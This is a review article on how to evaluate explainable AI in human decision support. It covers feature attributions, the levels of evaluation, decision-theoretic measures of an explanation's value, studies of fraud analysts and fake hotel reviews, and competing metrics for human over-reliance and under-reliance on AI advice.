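# Evaluating explainable AI in complex decisions: what a rigorous benchmark for human-AI decision support would require

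## Explanations, decision support and the three levels of evaluation

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns decision support, in which an AI system advises on a case and a person makes the final decision. For example, a loan officer may consult a credit score, or a radiologist may read a scan that an AI system has already marked. Developers often add an explanation, which is information shown with the advice and meant to convey why the system gave it. Whether people decide better with such explanations is an empirical question, and the methods for answering it differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish.

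### A fraud analyst's screen

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online merchant that checks its orders for card fraud. A machine-learning model scores every transaction from 0 to 1000. The merchant's system automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and most of the orders that reach a human analyst fall between the two. The analyst sees the model's score, the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. In some versions of the screen, she also sees the six features (inputs to the model) that changed the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. She can approve the order, decline it, or escalate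 it to a senior colleague, who is more likely to get it right but needs far more time.

Here the score is the advice and the coloured list is the explanation. A score only becomes right or wrong advice once someone turns it into a recommendation, so suppose that 560 or more means "decline". An analyst who was about to approve an order, sees a score of 600 and declines it has relied on the advice. Reliance is observable in whether the final decision follows the advice, especially when the analyst initially disagreed with it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, usually measured by questionnaire. The two can differ, since an analyst may rate the model highly and still overrule it every day. In common usage, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when, and only when, it is better than one's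 own judgement. Researchers have several competing formal definitions of this idea.

An analyst working with a model achieves complementary performance when she does better than either she or the model would alone. She may improve a great deal with the model's help and still fall short of this standard because she makes more errors than the model does alone. In that case, the merchant could drop her review without losing accuracy.

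To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment also needs a control condition with AI-only support, in which people see the advice without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a well-known experiment by Lundberg and colleagues that lacked one. Five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen during surgery, with and without an AI system that explained its warnings. They did better with the system, but the warnings alone might have produced the whole gain. The fraud experiment included AI-only support and two kinds of placebo explanation, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. One listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. If a placebo works as well as the real explanation, any gain over AI-only support comes from having extra material on the screen,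 perhaps because it slows people down, and not from the content of that material.

When people see the advice also matters. In a concurrent protocol they see it from the start, as the fraud analysts did. In a sequential protocol they first decide alone, then see the advice and may revise their decision. The sequential protocol records each person's own judgement, so the experimenter can directly observe how much they rely on the advice. It also changes the task, because people who have just committed to an answer may treat advice differently.

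### Kinds of explanation

The coloured list is an example of feature attribution, which assigns each input a number showing how far it pushed the output up or down. Two popular methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

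SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. For example, a fraud model might use two features and have an average score of 520. For one purchase, knowing only that the shipping address is new raises the expected score to 560, knowing only that the buyer's connection is foreign raises it to 540, and knowing both raises it to 600. The address therefore adds 40 points if it is considered first and 60 if it is considered second, and SHAP credits it with the average, 50. The connection adds 20 or 40, so it receives 30. Together they account for the 80-point difference between the average score and this purchase's score. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be considered.

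The analyst now knows what raised the score, but not whether a new address is good evidence of fraud for this customer, who may have moved house. A heatmap, which is a feature attribution for images, has the same limit. It overlays colour on the pixels that most influenced the output, so a radiologist can see where the model's evidence lay but not what kind of abnormality, if any, the model detected there.

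Other kinds of explanation give the user different material:

- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one by the model's measure, often with their outcomes. The analyst might see three earlier orders, two of them fraudulent. Those outcomes are evidence about the case in their own right, so any benefit may come from the extra evidence and not from insight into the model.
- A counterfactual names a small change to the case that would alter the output: had the shipping address matched the billing address, the score would have been 480 and the order would have gone through.
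- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, now often the work of a language model. It is the easiest kind to read, but nothing in the prose shows whether the stated reasons played any part in producing the advice.

Some models need no such addition, at least in principle. A short decision tree, or a formula with a handful of weights, is interpretable by design because a reader can follow the same steps as the computer. The merchant's model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and nobody can follow all of them at once. A separate procedure had to produce its explanations afterwards, and researchers call such explanations post-hoc. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, describe LIME and SHAP as working from a simplified approximation of the model. This raises the question of faithfulness, which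 is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation needs to be. Some hold that unfaithful explanations mislead, others that a rough account can be enough for a given user and task. Pinto and Paquette want high but not perfect faithfulness.

A model that is interpretable by design may not help its user, because someone still has to present the decision tree or the weights to her, and she has to make sense of them. Pinto and Paquette conclude that evaluating an interpretable model can always be treated as evaluating an explanation. On that view, interpretable models face the same tests as models that need a separate explanation.

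### What explanations are for

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that AI systems don't need explanations when errors do little harm or when long use has shown that the system works, as with sorting mail by postal code. They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that the designers could not specify everything they wanted from the system. For example, a clinical model may aim to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify, because no error bar can account for a goal that the designers left out.

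People fill such gaps for different purposes. An engineer debugging the fraud model wants to know whether it depends on something absurd, such as the last digits of an internet address. A customer whose order the merchant declined wants grounds to contest the decision, and a company may need to satisfy a regulator. The analyst wants to get the next case right. An explanation can help one of these people and not another, so explanations for decision support should be judged by whether people who see them decide better than people who see the same advice without them. An explanation that fails this test may still be good for debugging.

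Law has made the question practical in the European Union. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interpret and override the output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it; the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right for people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. Under the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the oversight rule applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products; the law firm Cobalt gives recruitment and credit assessment as examples of the former and medical devices as an example of the latter. The right to explanation keeps the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, although the rule that classes the listed systems as high-risk does not itself apply until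 December 2027. (Systems meant mainly to detect fraud are not high-risk, according to a legal note on Mondaq, so the analyst's screen would probably escape both provisions.)

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the classification of tests that most later work uses. Its three levels differ in whether people take part and in how closely the task resembles the real one.

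Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it mentions. This requires little beyond computing time and avoids recruitment and ethical approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the property in question, but they also allow it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. A finding that one method gives shorter explanations than another is evidence of better explanations only if someone has shown that shorter explanations help.

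Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Lay participants are cheaper than professionals and easier to recruit in large numbers, and the experimenter can control the difficulty of an abstract task. The aim is to learn something general, such as which form of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would alter the output (counterfactual simulation). These are proxy tasks, which stand in for the real decision. A fraud analyst, for example, sees the model's score on her screen and does not have to predict it.

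Pinto and Paquette argue that forward simulation is a real test of an explanation, because participants can predict the model accurately only if the explanation is faithful and they have understood it. They add a caveat, which their own questionnaire illustrates. Participants compare a grid of blue and white cells with the patterns learned by a neural network that detects students who "game" a tutoring program. A careful participant could match the cells correctly without knowing what the model is for. Later experiments have also found that success on a proxy task poorly predicts success on the real decision.

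Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with the people who will use it, on their actual task or a shortened version of it, and measures outcomes such as errors caught or discrimination avoided. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the AI's explanations with those human colleagues would give. Amarasinghe and colleagues ask for four things at this level: a real task with measures that match the organisation's goals, real data, real users, and a design with enough cases and the right controls to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

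Such experiments are expensive, which limits their design. The fraud experiment compared seven versions of the screen on 500 transactions each, 3,500 reviews in all, with only three professional analysts. That was too few to assign different analysts to different versions, so the researchers randomised the transactions instead and introduced the versions in stages. As a result, any improvement with practice could be confused with the effect of the screen. An application-grounded result is the most direct evidence available on whether an explanation helps, but it is specific to one task and one group of users, and it does not directly measure faithfulness.

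Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the three levels to inform one another. They described a table with a row for every real task and a column for every explanation method, where each cell records how well people performed the task with that method. Patterns in the table might show which tasks have similar needs, and so which method to try on a new one. They guessed that the time available, the user's expertise and whether the explanation covers one decision or the whole model would matter. To fill the table, they called for shared repositories of real problems, with domain experts ready to evaluate methods on them. This is already the outline of a benchmark for decision support, but they recognized that it would be hard to build because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

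### How often researchers test explanations on people

Very few papers supply material for even one cell. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature. They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested evaluation with people, and 16 of those were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some form of human study, which is 0.7% of the original total.

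That percentage is probably too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" almost directly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It could easily miss an abstract reporting that twelve radiologists read scans with and without heatmaps. The total of 18,254 also includes papers with no new method to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users. The samples differ, and the true share for papers that propose a method may well be closer to Nauta's figure. On either estimate, most papers that call a method explainable do not test it with users.

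The 128 studies vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some relied on two or three specialists. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously flawed one. Suh and colleagues counted any experiment with people as validation, whatever it measured, so fewer than 128 must have tested whether people made better decisions.

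## Decision theory: how much an explanation could be worth

Even an experiment that measures decisions can have results that are hard to interpret. Suppose fraud analysts who see the coloured list of features decide correctly two percentage points more often than analysts who see only the score. That may be nearly all of the possible gain on this task, or only a small part of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out the possible gain by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

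### Decision problems

A decision problem, as Guo and colleagues define it, has five parts:

- the actions open to the decision-maker, such as approving or declining an order;
- the possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown to her when she decides (the order is genuine or fraudulent);
- a utility function u(a, s), which gives the score for taking action a when the true state is s;
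- a prior p(s), the probability of each state before she looks at the case;
- the signals v, which are everything she sees before deciding: the features of the case, the AI's prediction and any explanation.

The ideal agent also knows how often each signal occurs together with each state. After seeing a signal, she can therefore use Bayes's rule to calculate p(s | v), the probability of each state given that signal.

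Two reference scores follow. The rational baseline is the best expected score possible without looking at the individual case:

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

For each action, the agent averages the utility over the possible states, weighted by the prior, and then takes the action with the highest average. The rational benchmark is her expected score when she sees the signals and picks the best action for each one:

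R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

The difference, R(V) − R(∅), is the value of information. No one who has only these signals can expect to score above R(V).

Suppose that approving a genuine order earns the merchant $10, approving a fraudulent one costs $30, and declining an order earns nothing. Every 100 orders divide as follows.

| Type of order | Genuine | Fraudulent | Profit if all approved |
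|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar shipping address | 70 | 5 | $550 |
| New address, customer has reported a move | 9 | 1 | $60 |
| New address, no reported move | 1 | 14 | −$410 |

An agent who can't look at individual orders should approve them all, because that earns a baseline of $200 in total, or $2.00 an order, and declining them all earns nothing. If she sees only whether the address is new, she should approve the familiar addresses and decline the rest, which earns $5.50 an order. If she also sees which customers have reported a move, she can approve their orders too and earn $6.10. All the information is therefore worth $4.10 an order. The $6.10 benchmark is lower than the $8.00 that perfect foresight would earn, because even the ideal agent approves six fraudulent orders and declines one genuine one.

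### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

Suppose a model recommends declining every order with a new address and explains each recommendation with the words "new shipping address". An ideal agent who has read the order learns nothing from the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the same holds for any explanation that software computes from the features of the case and the prediction.

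Call the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. Anyone who has X and Ŷ could in principle calculate Z for herself, so seeing it cannot change the probability she gives to any state. With the same probabilities she chooses the same action in every case, and her expected score stays the same:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The formal proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without further access to the true state, the first is never worth more than the second. Economists call the first signal a garbling of the second. Here one can produce either set of signals from the other, by calculating Z or deleting it, so the two sets are worth the same. By the same reasoning, if X contains every input that the model used, the prediction adds no value either.

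That last result is consistent with AI advice helping people in many tasks, because the ideal agent already knows how often every combination of features ends in fraud. A real analyst doesn't, and a model trained on many past orders can pass some of that knowledge on to her. Seeing similar past cases and their outcomes can help her for the same reason. The proposition rules out only one benefit, which is new evidence about the case at hand. It doesn't apply to a system that looks up something the analyst cannot see, such as a report from the customer's bank, and includes it in the explanation.

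Explanations that the proposition covers can help only by making it easier for a limited reasoner to use information she already has. Guo and colleagues describe two such reasoners. The first takes in only a blurred version of the features, like an analyst who skims a long order history, and may find a short list of the important features easier to use. The second has accurate beliefs but chooses erratically, perhaps for lack of time. She may get a better idea of when the advice is right by checking whether the highlighted features match her expectations. Neither benefit extends to someone who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome. She would need an explanation that directly stated something about the outcome, such as the probability that the AI is correct. Experiments that give lay participants an unfamiliar task may have this problem. These accounts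 are plausible, but Guo and colleagues offer them as intuitions and do not test them on people.

### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value of explanation is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain by using all the features instead of none. In the fraud example, it is $4.10. It depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation method. Guo and colleagues use it to screen tasks, because if the features are worth little, no explanation of them can be worth much.

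The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's decisions do not already capture. To measure it, researchers record the decisions people make without the explanation. They then calculate R(Aᴴ), the score of an ideal agent who sees only those decisions, and subtract it from R(X). Suppose the fraud analysts see only the advice and follow it. Their decisions then reveal only whether the address is new. R(Aᴴ) is $5.50, so the human-complementary value is $0.60 an order.

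The behavioural value is the explanation's actual effect on people, measured as their average score with it minus their average score without it, ideally in a randomised experiment. If the words "new shipping address" prompt some analysts to check for a reported move and average profit rises to $5.80, the behavioural value is $0.30, half of what was available. The behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation score below the baseline. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants the prior might have helped them as much.

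Evaluators can also split the first two values to compare explanation methods. R(Z), the score of an ideal agent who sees only the explanation, shows how much a method conveys on its own. The rest of the theoretic value has to come from the features.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores 0.5 either way, so she should order one when the probability of disease is above 0.5. Using MIMIC, a collection of hospital records and chest radiographs, they estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, and conclude that explanations could help. They then compare LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar past case, those with the same predicted label as the patient and those with the opposite label. The past cases convey more on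 their own than LIME or SHAP, but all four methods convey far less than 0.12.

The researchers generated the "human" decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiology reports, so no physician made any of them. They inferred heart disease from two blood tests, and they chose the score of 0.5 for demonstration. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is not evidence about how much a heatmap would help a doctor.

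### Fake hotel reviews

A study with real participants better illustrates what the calculation can reveal. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used an existing set of 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half made up by paid online workers. Lai and Tan trained a simple linear classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it correctly labelled 87% of the remaining 320.

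They recruited 80 crowd workers for each version of the screen. After three practice reviews, each worker judged 20 reviews for 5 cents apiece, plus a bonus of 2 cents for every correct answer. The heatmap shaded the ten words in the review that the classifier weighted most heavily. The examples were the two most similar training reviews, one genuine and one fake.

| What participants saw with the review | Correct answers |
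|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's label | 61.9% |
| AI's label and similar examples | 69.7% |
| AI's label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| AI's label and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Explanations without the label helped only slightly. In another version, participants saw the label with a heatmap that shaded the same number of words, chosen at random.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated the behavioural value of each explanation over the label alone. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), examples by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) and random heatmaps, which served as a placebo, by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). The content of the real heatmaps therefore accounts for perhaps 0.03 of their 0.10 gain, and the intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap widely. Without the placebo, one would naturally have credited the whole gain to the content.

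Lai and Tan inferred that people had learned something useful from the real word weights, because participants followed the AI's label on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, a statistically significant difference. (They call this rate "trust", but it measures reliance.) The higher rate doesn't show that people knew when to follow the AI. A person who followed the label on 78.7% of reviews, with no idea which labels were right, would be correct 71.2% of the time, by following 78.7% of the correct labels (87% of the total) and rejecting 21.3% of the wrong ones (13%). Participants with the heatmap scored 72.5%, barely better. They were also not significantly more likely to follow a correct label than an incorrect one. People even followed the AI more when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

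So the explanations seem to have worked mainly by persuading people to defer to an AI that was much better than they were. The same persuasion would do harm when the AI is worse than its user. Experimenters need a placebo to detect this persuasion, and they also need cases that the AI gets wrong.

In an earlier reanalysis, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. Their baseline is the better of two policies, always following the AI or always following one's own judgement. Here the better policy is always following the AI, which scores 87%, more than the average of any group in the experiment. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal agent who can choose between the AI's label and a person's own judgement on each review. It was only marginally higher than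 the baseline, because people who judge at close to chance have little to add. Guo, Wu and colleagues also divide participants' losses into those from relying on the AI too much or too little and those from relying on it in the wrong cases.

The 2025 paper uses a different baseline, which excludes the AI's label along with everything else, so it is only about 50% on a set of reviews that is half fake. The theoretic value above this baseline is large, but anyone who copies the AI gets at least 37 percentage points of it. A large theoretic value therefore does not mean that an explanation can add much to the advice. Researchers should also report R(Ŷ), the score of an ideal agent who sees only the advice, and measure the room for improvement from that score.

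By contrast, in two tasks from Bansal and colleagues, where people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, explanations added almost no information beyond what participants' own decisions conveyed. Guo and colleagues estimate effects of between −0.02 and 0.01. They say their method would have predicted this failure, but that claim is too strong. In the fraud example, the words "new shipping address" also give an ideal agent no information beyond the analysts' decisions, but they help by prompting the analysts to look for a reported move. If an explanation adds little information, that is a reason to expect little from it, but it could still help in this way.

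### What the calculation requires

The method applies only where researchers can establish the true state, which is often difficult outside the laboratory. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a physician who doesn't order a biopsy may never learn whether the patient was ill.

It also needs a utility function, and organisations may not agree on one. Doctors, for example, may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues reply that researchers can calculate the values for a range of utility functions. With two states, researchers can build each function from simple ones that have a single threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. In the fraud example the threshold is 25%, because an order above that risk loses money on average. If one explanation conveys at least as much as another at every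 threshold, it does so for every utility function. For the theoretic value, they propose taking the lowest result across all thresholds.

That lowest result will often be zero. A merchant with a 5% threshold should decline every order in the example, because even familiar addresses carry a 6.7% risk, so the information is worth nothing to it. The comparison is useful only if someone first narrows the thresholds to those that real users might have, which still requires some knowledge of their utilities.

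Limited data also makes the benchmark hard to estimate. Every radiograph is unique, so an agent who learned from a finite collection could match each image with its known outcome and appear to be perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases into clusters. They estimate the probability of each state within a cluster from one part of the data, test the resulting decisions on another part, and accept a clustering only if performance is nearly the same on both. But clustering discards detail that a person looking at the original image could use, so the benchmark may no longer be an upper limit on human performance. They acknowledge this and recommend that experiments show participants the clustered version. Lai and Tan's participants had read the full reviews, so the benchmark in that reanalysis is an estimate that a perceptive reader could in principle beat.

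Finally, people may know things that are not in the data. For example, an analyst might recognise a customer's name. Guo and colleagues suggest treating the analyst's decision without the explanation as evidence of what she knows. If an ideal agent does better with the model's features and her decision than with the features alone, she must have had private information, and the higher score becomes the upper limit. This test is sensible, but a choice between "approve" and "decline" captures very little of what she noticed. An explanation could prompt her to use knowledge that her first decision didn't reveal, so the corrected limit may still be too low.

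### Must an explanation let the user check the advice?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's recommendation. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. The user can trace the route far more quickly than she could search the maze herself, and if it crosses a wall, she rejects it and searches on her own. She can therefore benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than she is. Tracing the route can confirm that the maze has a solution, but a faulty route doesn't prove that it has none.

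Most explanations offer no such check. The fraud analyst's list of features does not show whether the order is fraudulent. An explanation can sometimes expose an obvious error, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons and sometimes reach the right answer for bad ones. Chance also affects whether a defendant reoffends, so no explanation could fully verify that prediction.

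Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies as evidence. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, which include Lai and Tan's, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people given the same advice with only a confidence score also achieved complementary performance. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, and they don't describe a systematic search for studies.

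Guo and colleagues reject the claim, arguing that verifiability matches usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the true state, and that explanations can help in other ways. A statement of the AI's general accuracy can help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any single recommendation. Similarly, the explanation "new shipping address" can lead an analyst to the fact that settles whether an order is fraudulent, without itself verifying the fraud.

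The two sides are closer than this suggests. The route through the maze is computed from the maze, so by Proposition 1 it is worthless to an ideal agent, and it helps people only because searching is hard for them. Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree, and they expect an explanation that shows 90% of the route to help by making the check easier. On that reading, the analyst who looks for a reported move is verifying the advice with less effort. This protects the theory from the counterexample but makes it harder to test, because one could say that almost any helpful explanation made checking easier. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring in advance how long people take to check the advice with and without each explanation, then testing whether the time saved predicts how much decisions improve.

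Lai and Tan's experiment cannot settle the dispute. Its explanations raised accuracy without allowing verification, which supports Guo and colleagues if the question is whether explanations can improve decisions at all. But no group came near the AI's own score, so the experiment does not contradict Fok and Weld's claim, which is about complementary performance.

### When an experiment can call a decision wrong

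Researchers often go beyond measuring an effect and conclude that participants relied on the AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that this conclusion is justified only if participants had enough information to identify the best decision, at least in principle. They also want researchers to judge a decision by its expected score, not its outcome. Taking an umbrella when rain is likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry.

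Participants need to know the possible actions and states and how their decisions will be scored, and the experimenters should use the same scoring rule in their analysis. Participants also need either the probability of each state given what they see, or enough information to calculate it, such as the prior and a set of past cases with outcomes. When an experiment meets these conditions, a poor score can have four sources: participants started from the wrong prior, failed to extract the information from the display, updated their beliefs incorrectly, or chose the wrong action for their beliefs. Misunderstood instructions can contribute to any of these. If the conditions aren't met, experimenters can't tell a poor decision from a reasonable guess about an unclear task.

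Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of a flight, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed and a percentage described as "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know that the model is 80% accurate overall and that each mistake costs them 50 cents. They don't know how often flights are delayed, or what information the confidence figure takes into account. Participants who also see an explanation follow wrong predictions more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. This conclusion doesn't follow, because participants didn't have enough information to work out when to follow the model. The experimenters could fix this by telling participants the probability that each prediction is correct, given the flight's details and the prediction itself.

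To see how common the problem is, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of these the task had a true answer, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. The other experiments may still be informative. If participants are randomly assigned and those with an explanation score higher, the explanation caused the improvement, but the researchers cannot conclude that participants without one decided badly.

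In Lai and Tan's study, participants who saw only the AI's label could not know that it was right 87% of the time, so it is unfair to call their frequent disagreement with it under-reliance. The group that also saw the accuracy figure had much better reason to follow the label, so its score of 74.6% is stronger evidence of under-reliance.

Hullman and colleagues argue that if an experiment relies on professionals' own knowledge of how common a disease is, instead of telling them, it also tests whether their beliefs match the researchers' data. A radiologist from a hospital where the disease is rare could score badly on a set of scans in which half the patients have it, even if she reads every scan well. Hullman and colleagues suggest a sequential protocol, in which researchers evaluate how well each person chooses between her own first judgement and the advice. Telling participants everything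 also makes the experiment less realistic, because few clinicians work with a stated prevalence and a fixed penalty for each error. Hullman and colleagues accept that applying results from a controlled experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith".

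## Measures of reliance and appropriate trust

Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires and reliance from recorded decisions. Measuring whether people follow the AI's advice in the right cases is harder, and the measures designed for this can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions.

### Trust as an attitude

Much of the research starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) summarises it as an attitude that a system will help its users in an uncertain situation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party.

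In a typical trust questionnaire, people rate how strongly they agree that the system is reliable, or that they can depend on it. In many experiments, they also report how confident they are in their own decisions, how useful and understandable they found the advice, and how much mental effort the task took. These answers measure different things. For example, a fraud analyst may find a list of features useful because it saves her reading time, whatever she thinks of the model's accuracy.

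Trust is appropriate when it matches how well the system performs. An analyst who thinks a model is right 95% of the time trusts it too much if the true figure is 80%. Jacovi and colleagues define a stricter standard, warranted trust, which must be caused by the system's trustworthiness. If an analyst trusts a model because its screen looks professional, her trust might match its accuracy by luck, but it isn't warranted, because she would trust a worse model with the same screen just as much. Any extra trust caused by a placebo explanation is unwarranted for the same reason.

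Trust scores predict reliance only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who gave the AI higher ratings also agreed with its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for just 18% of the variation in agreement (r = 0.425). Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower ratings, while those who used the AI's explanations more tended to give higher ones. If the evidence is the better guide to whether the advice is right, a designer who tried to maximise trust scores could discourage people from checking the evidence.

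Even a perfect correlation between trust and agreement would not show that people relied on the AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without assessing its advice. Another person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Researchers need to compare people's decisions with the correct answers to judge whether their reliance is appropriate.

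### Two analysts with the same score

Suppose that two fraud analysts, A and B, each review the same 100 orders. They first decide alone, then see the AI's recommendation to approve or decline and make a final decision. Their first decisions happen to be identical:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 58 | 12 |
| Analyst wrong at first | 22 | 8 |

Each analyst alone gets 70 orders right, and the AI gets 80. Analyst and AI are both right on 58 orders and both wrong on 8. Because each order has only two options, they agree on those 66 and disagree on the other 34. Both analysts keep their first answer when the AI agrees with it. When it disagrees, A always switches to the AI's answer. B switches on 16 of the 22 orders where the AI is right and on 6 of the 12 where it is wrong, keeping the correct answer on the other 6. Both analysts finish with 80 correct decisions,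 A with 58 + 22 and B with 58 + 16 + 6.

The simplest behavioural measures count how often people follow the advice:

Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

Switch fraction = switches to the advice / cases where the first decision differed from it

A has an agreement fraction and a switch fraction of 100%. B has an agreement fraction of 88% and a switch fraction of 65%. An analyst who never looked at the advice would still have an agreement fraction of 66%, which is why *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases of initial disagreement. It also reports accuracy in those cases, but here A and B are equally accurate, each getting 22 of the 34 right.

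When the decision is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If an analyst first puts the risk of fraud at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and moves to 30%, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down.) Like agreement and switching, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was right.

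Over-reliance and under-reliance do take this into account. In the common usage, they are the following rates:

Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given

Under-reliance = right advice rejected / right advice given

Analyst A accepts all 20 pieces of wrong advice and all 80 pieces of correct advice, so her over-reliance is 100% and her under-reliance is zero. Analyst B accepts 14 of the 20 wrong pieces and rejects 6 of the 80 correct ones, so her over-reliance is 70% and her under-reliance is 7.5%. For each analyst, eight of the errors counted as over-reliance are ones she had already made on her own.

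Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance differently. They count only the cases where the advice led a person to change a right first decision to a wrong one, and divide that count by all cases of initial disagreement. On this formula, A's over-reliance is 12/34, or 35%, and B's is 18%. Someone who took A's figure from a paper using this formula and B's from a paper using the common one would see 35% against 70%, and conclude that B was the one who relied too much.

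### Eight combinations of decision and advice

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis set out how three schools of thought label them, as do Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. The last two columns below show how many of each analyst's orders fall into each row.

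| First | Advice | Final | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 22 | 16 |
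| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 0 | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 58 | 58 |

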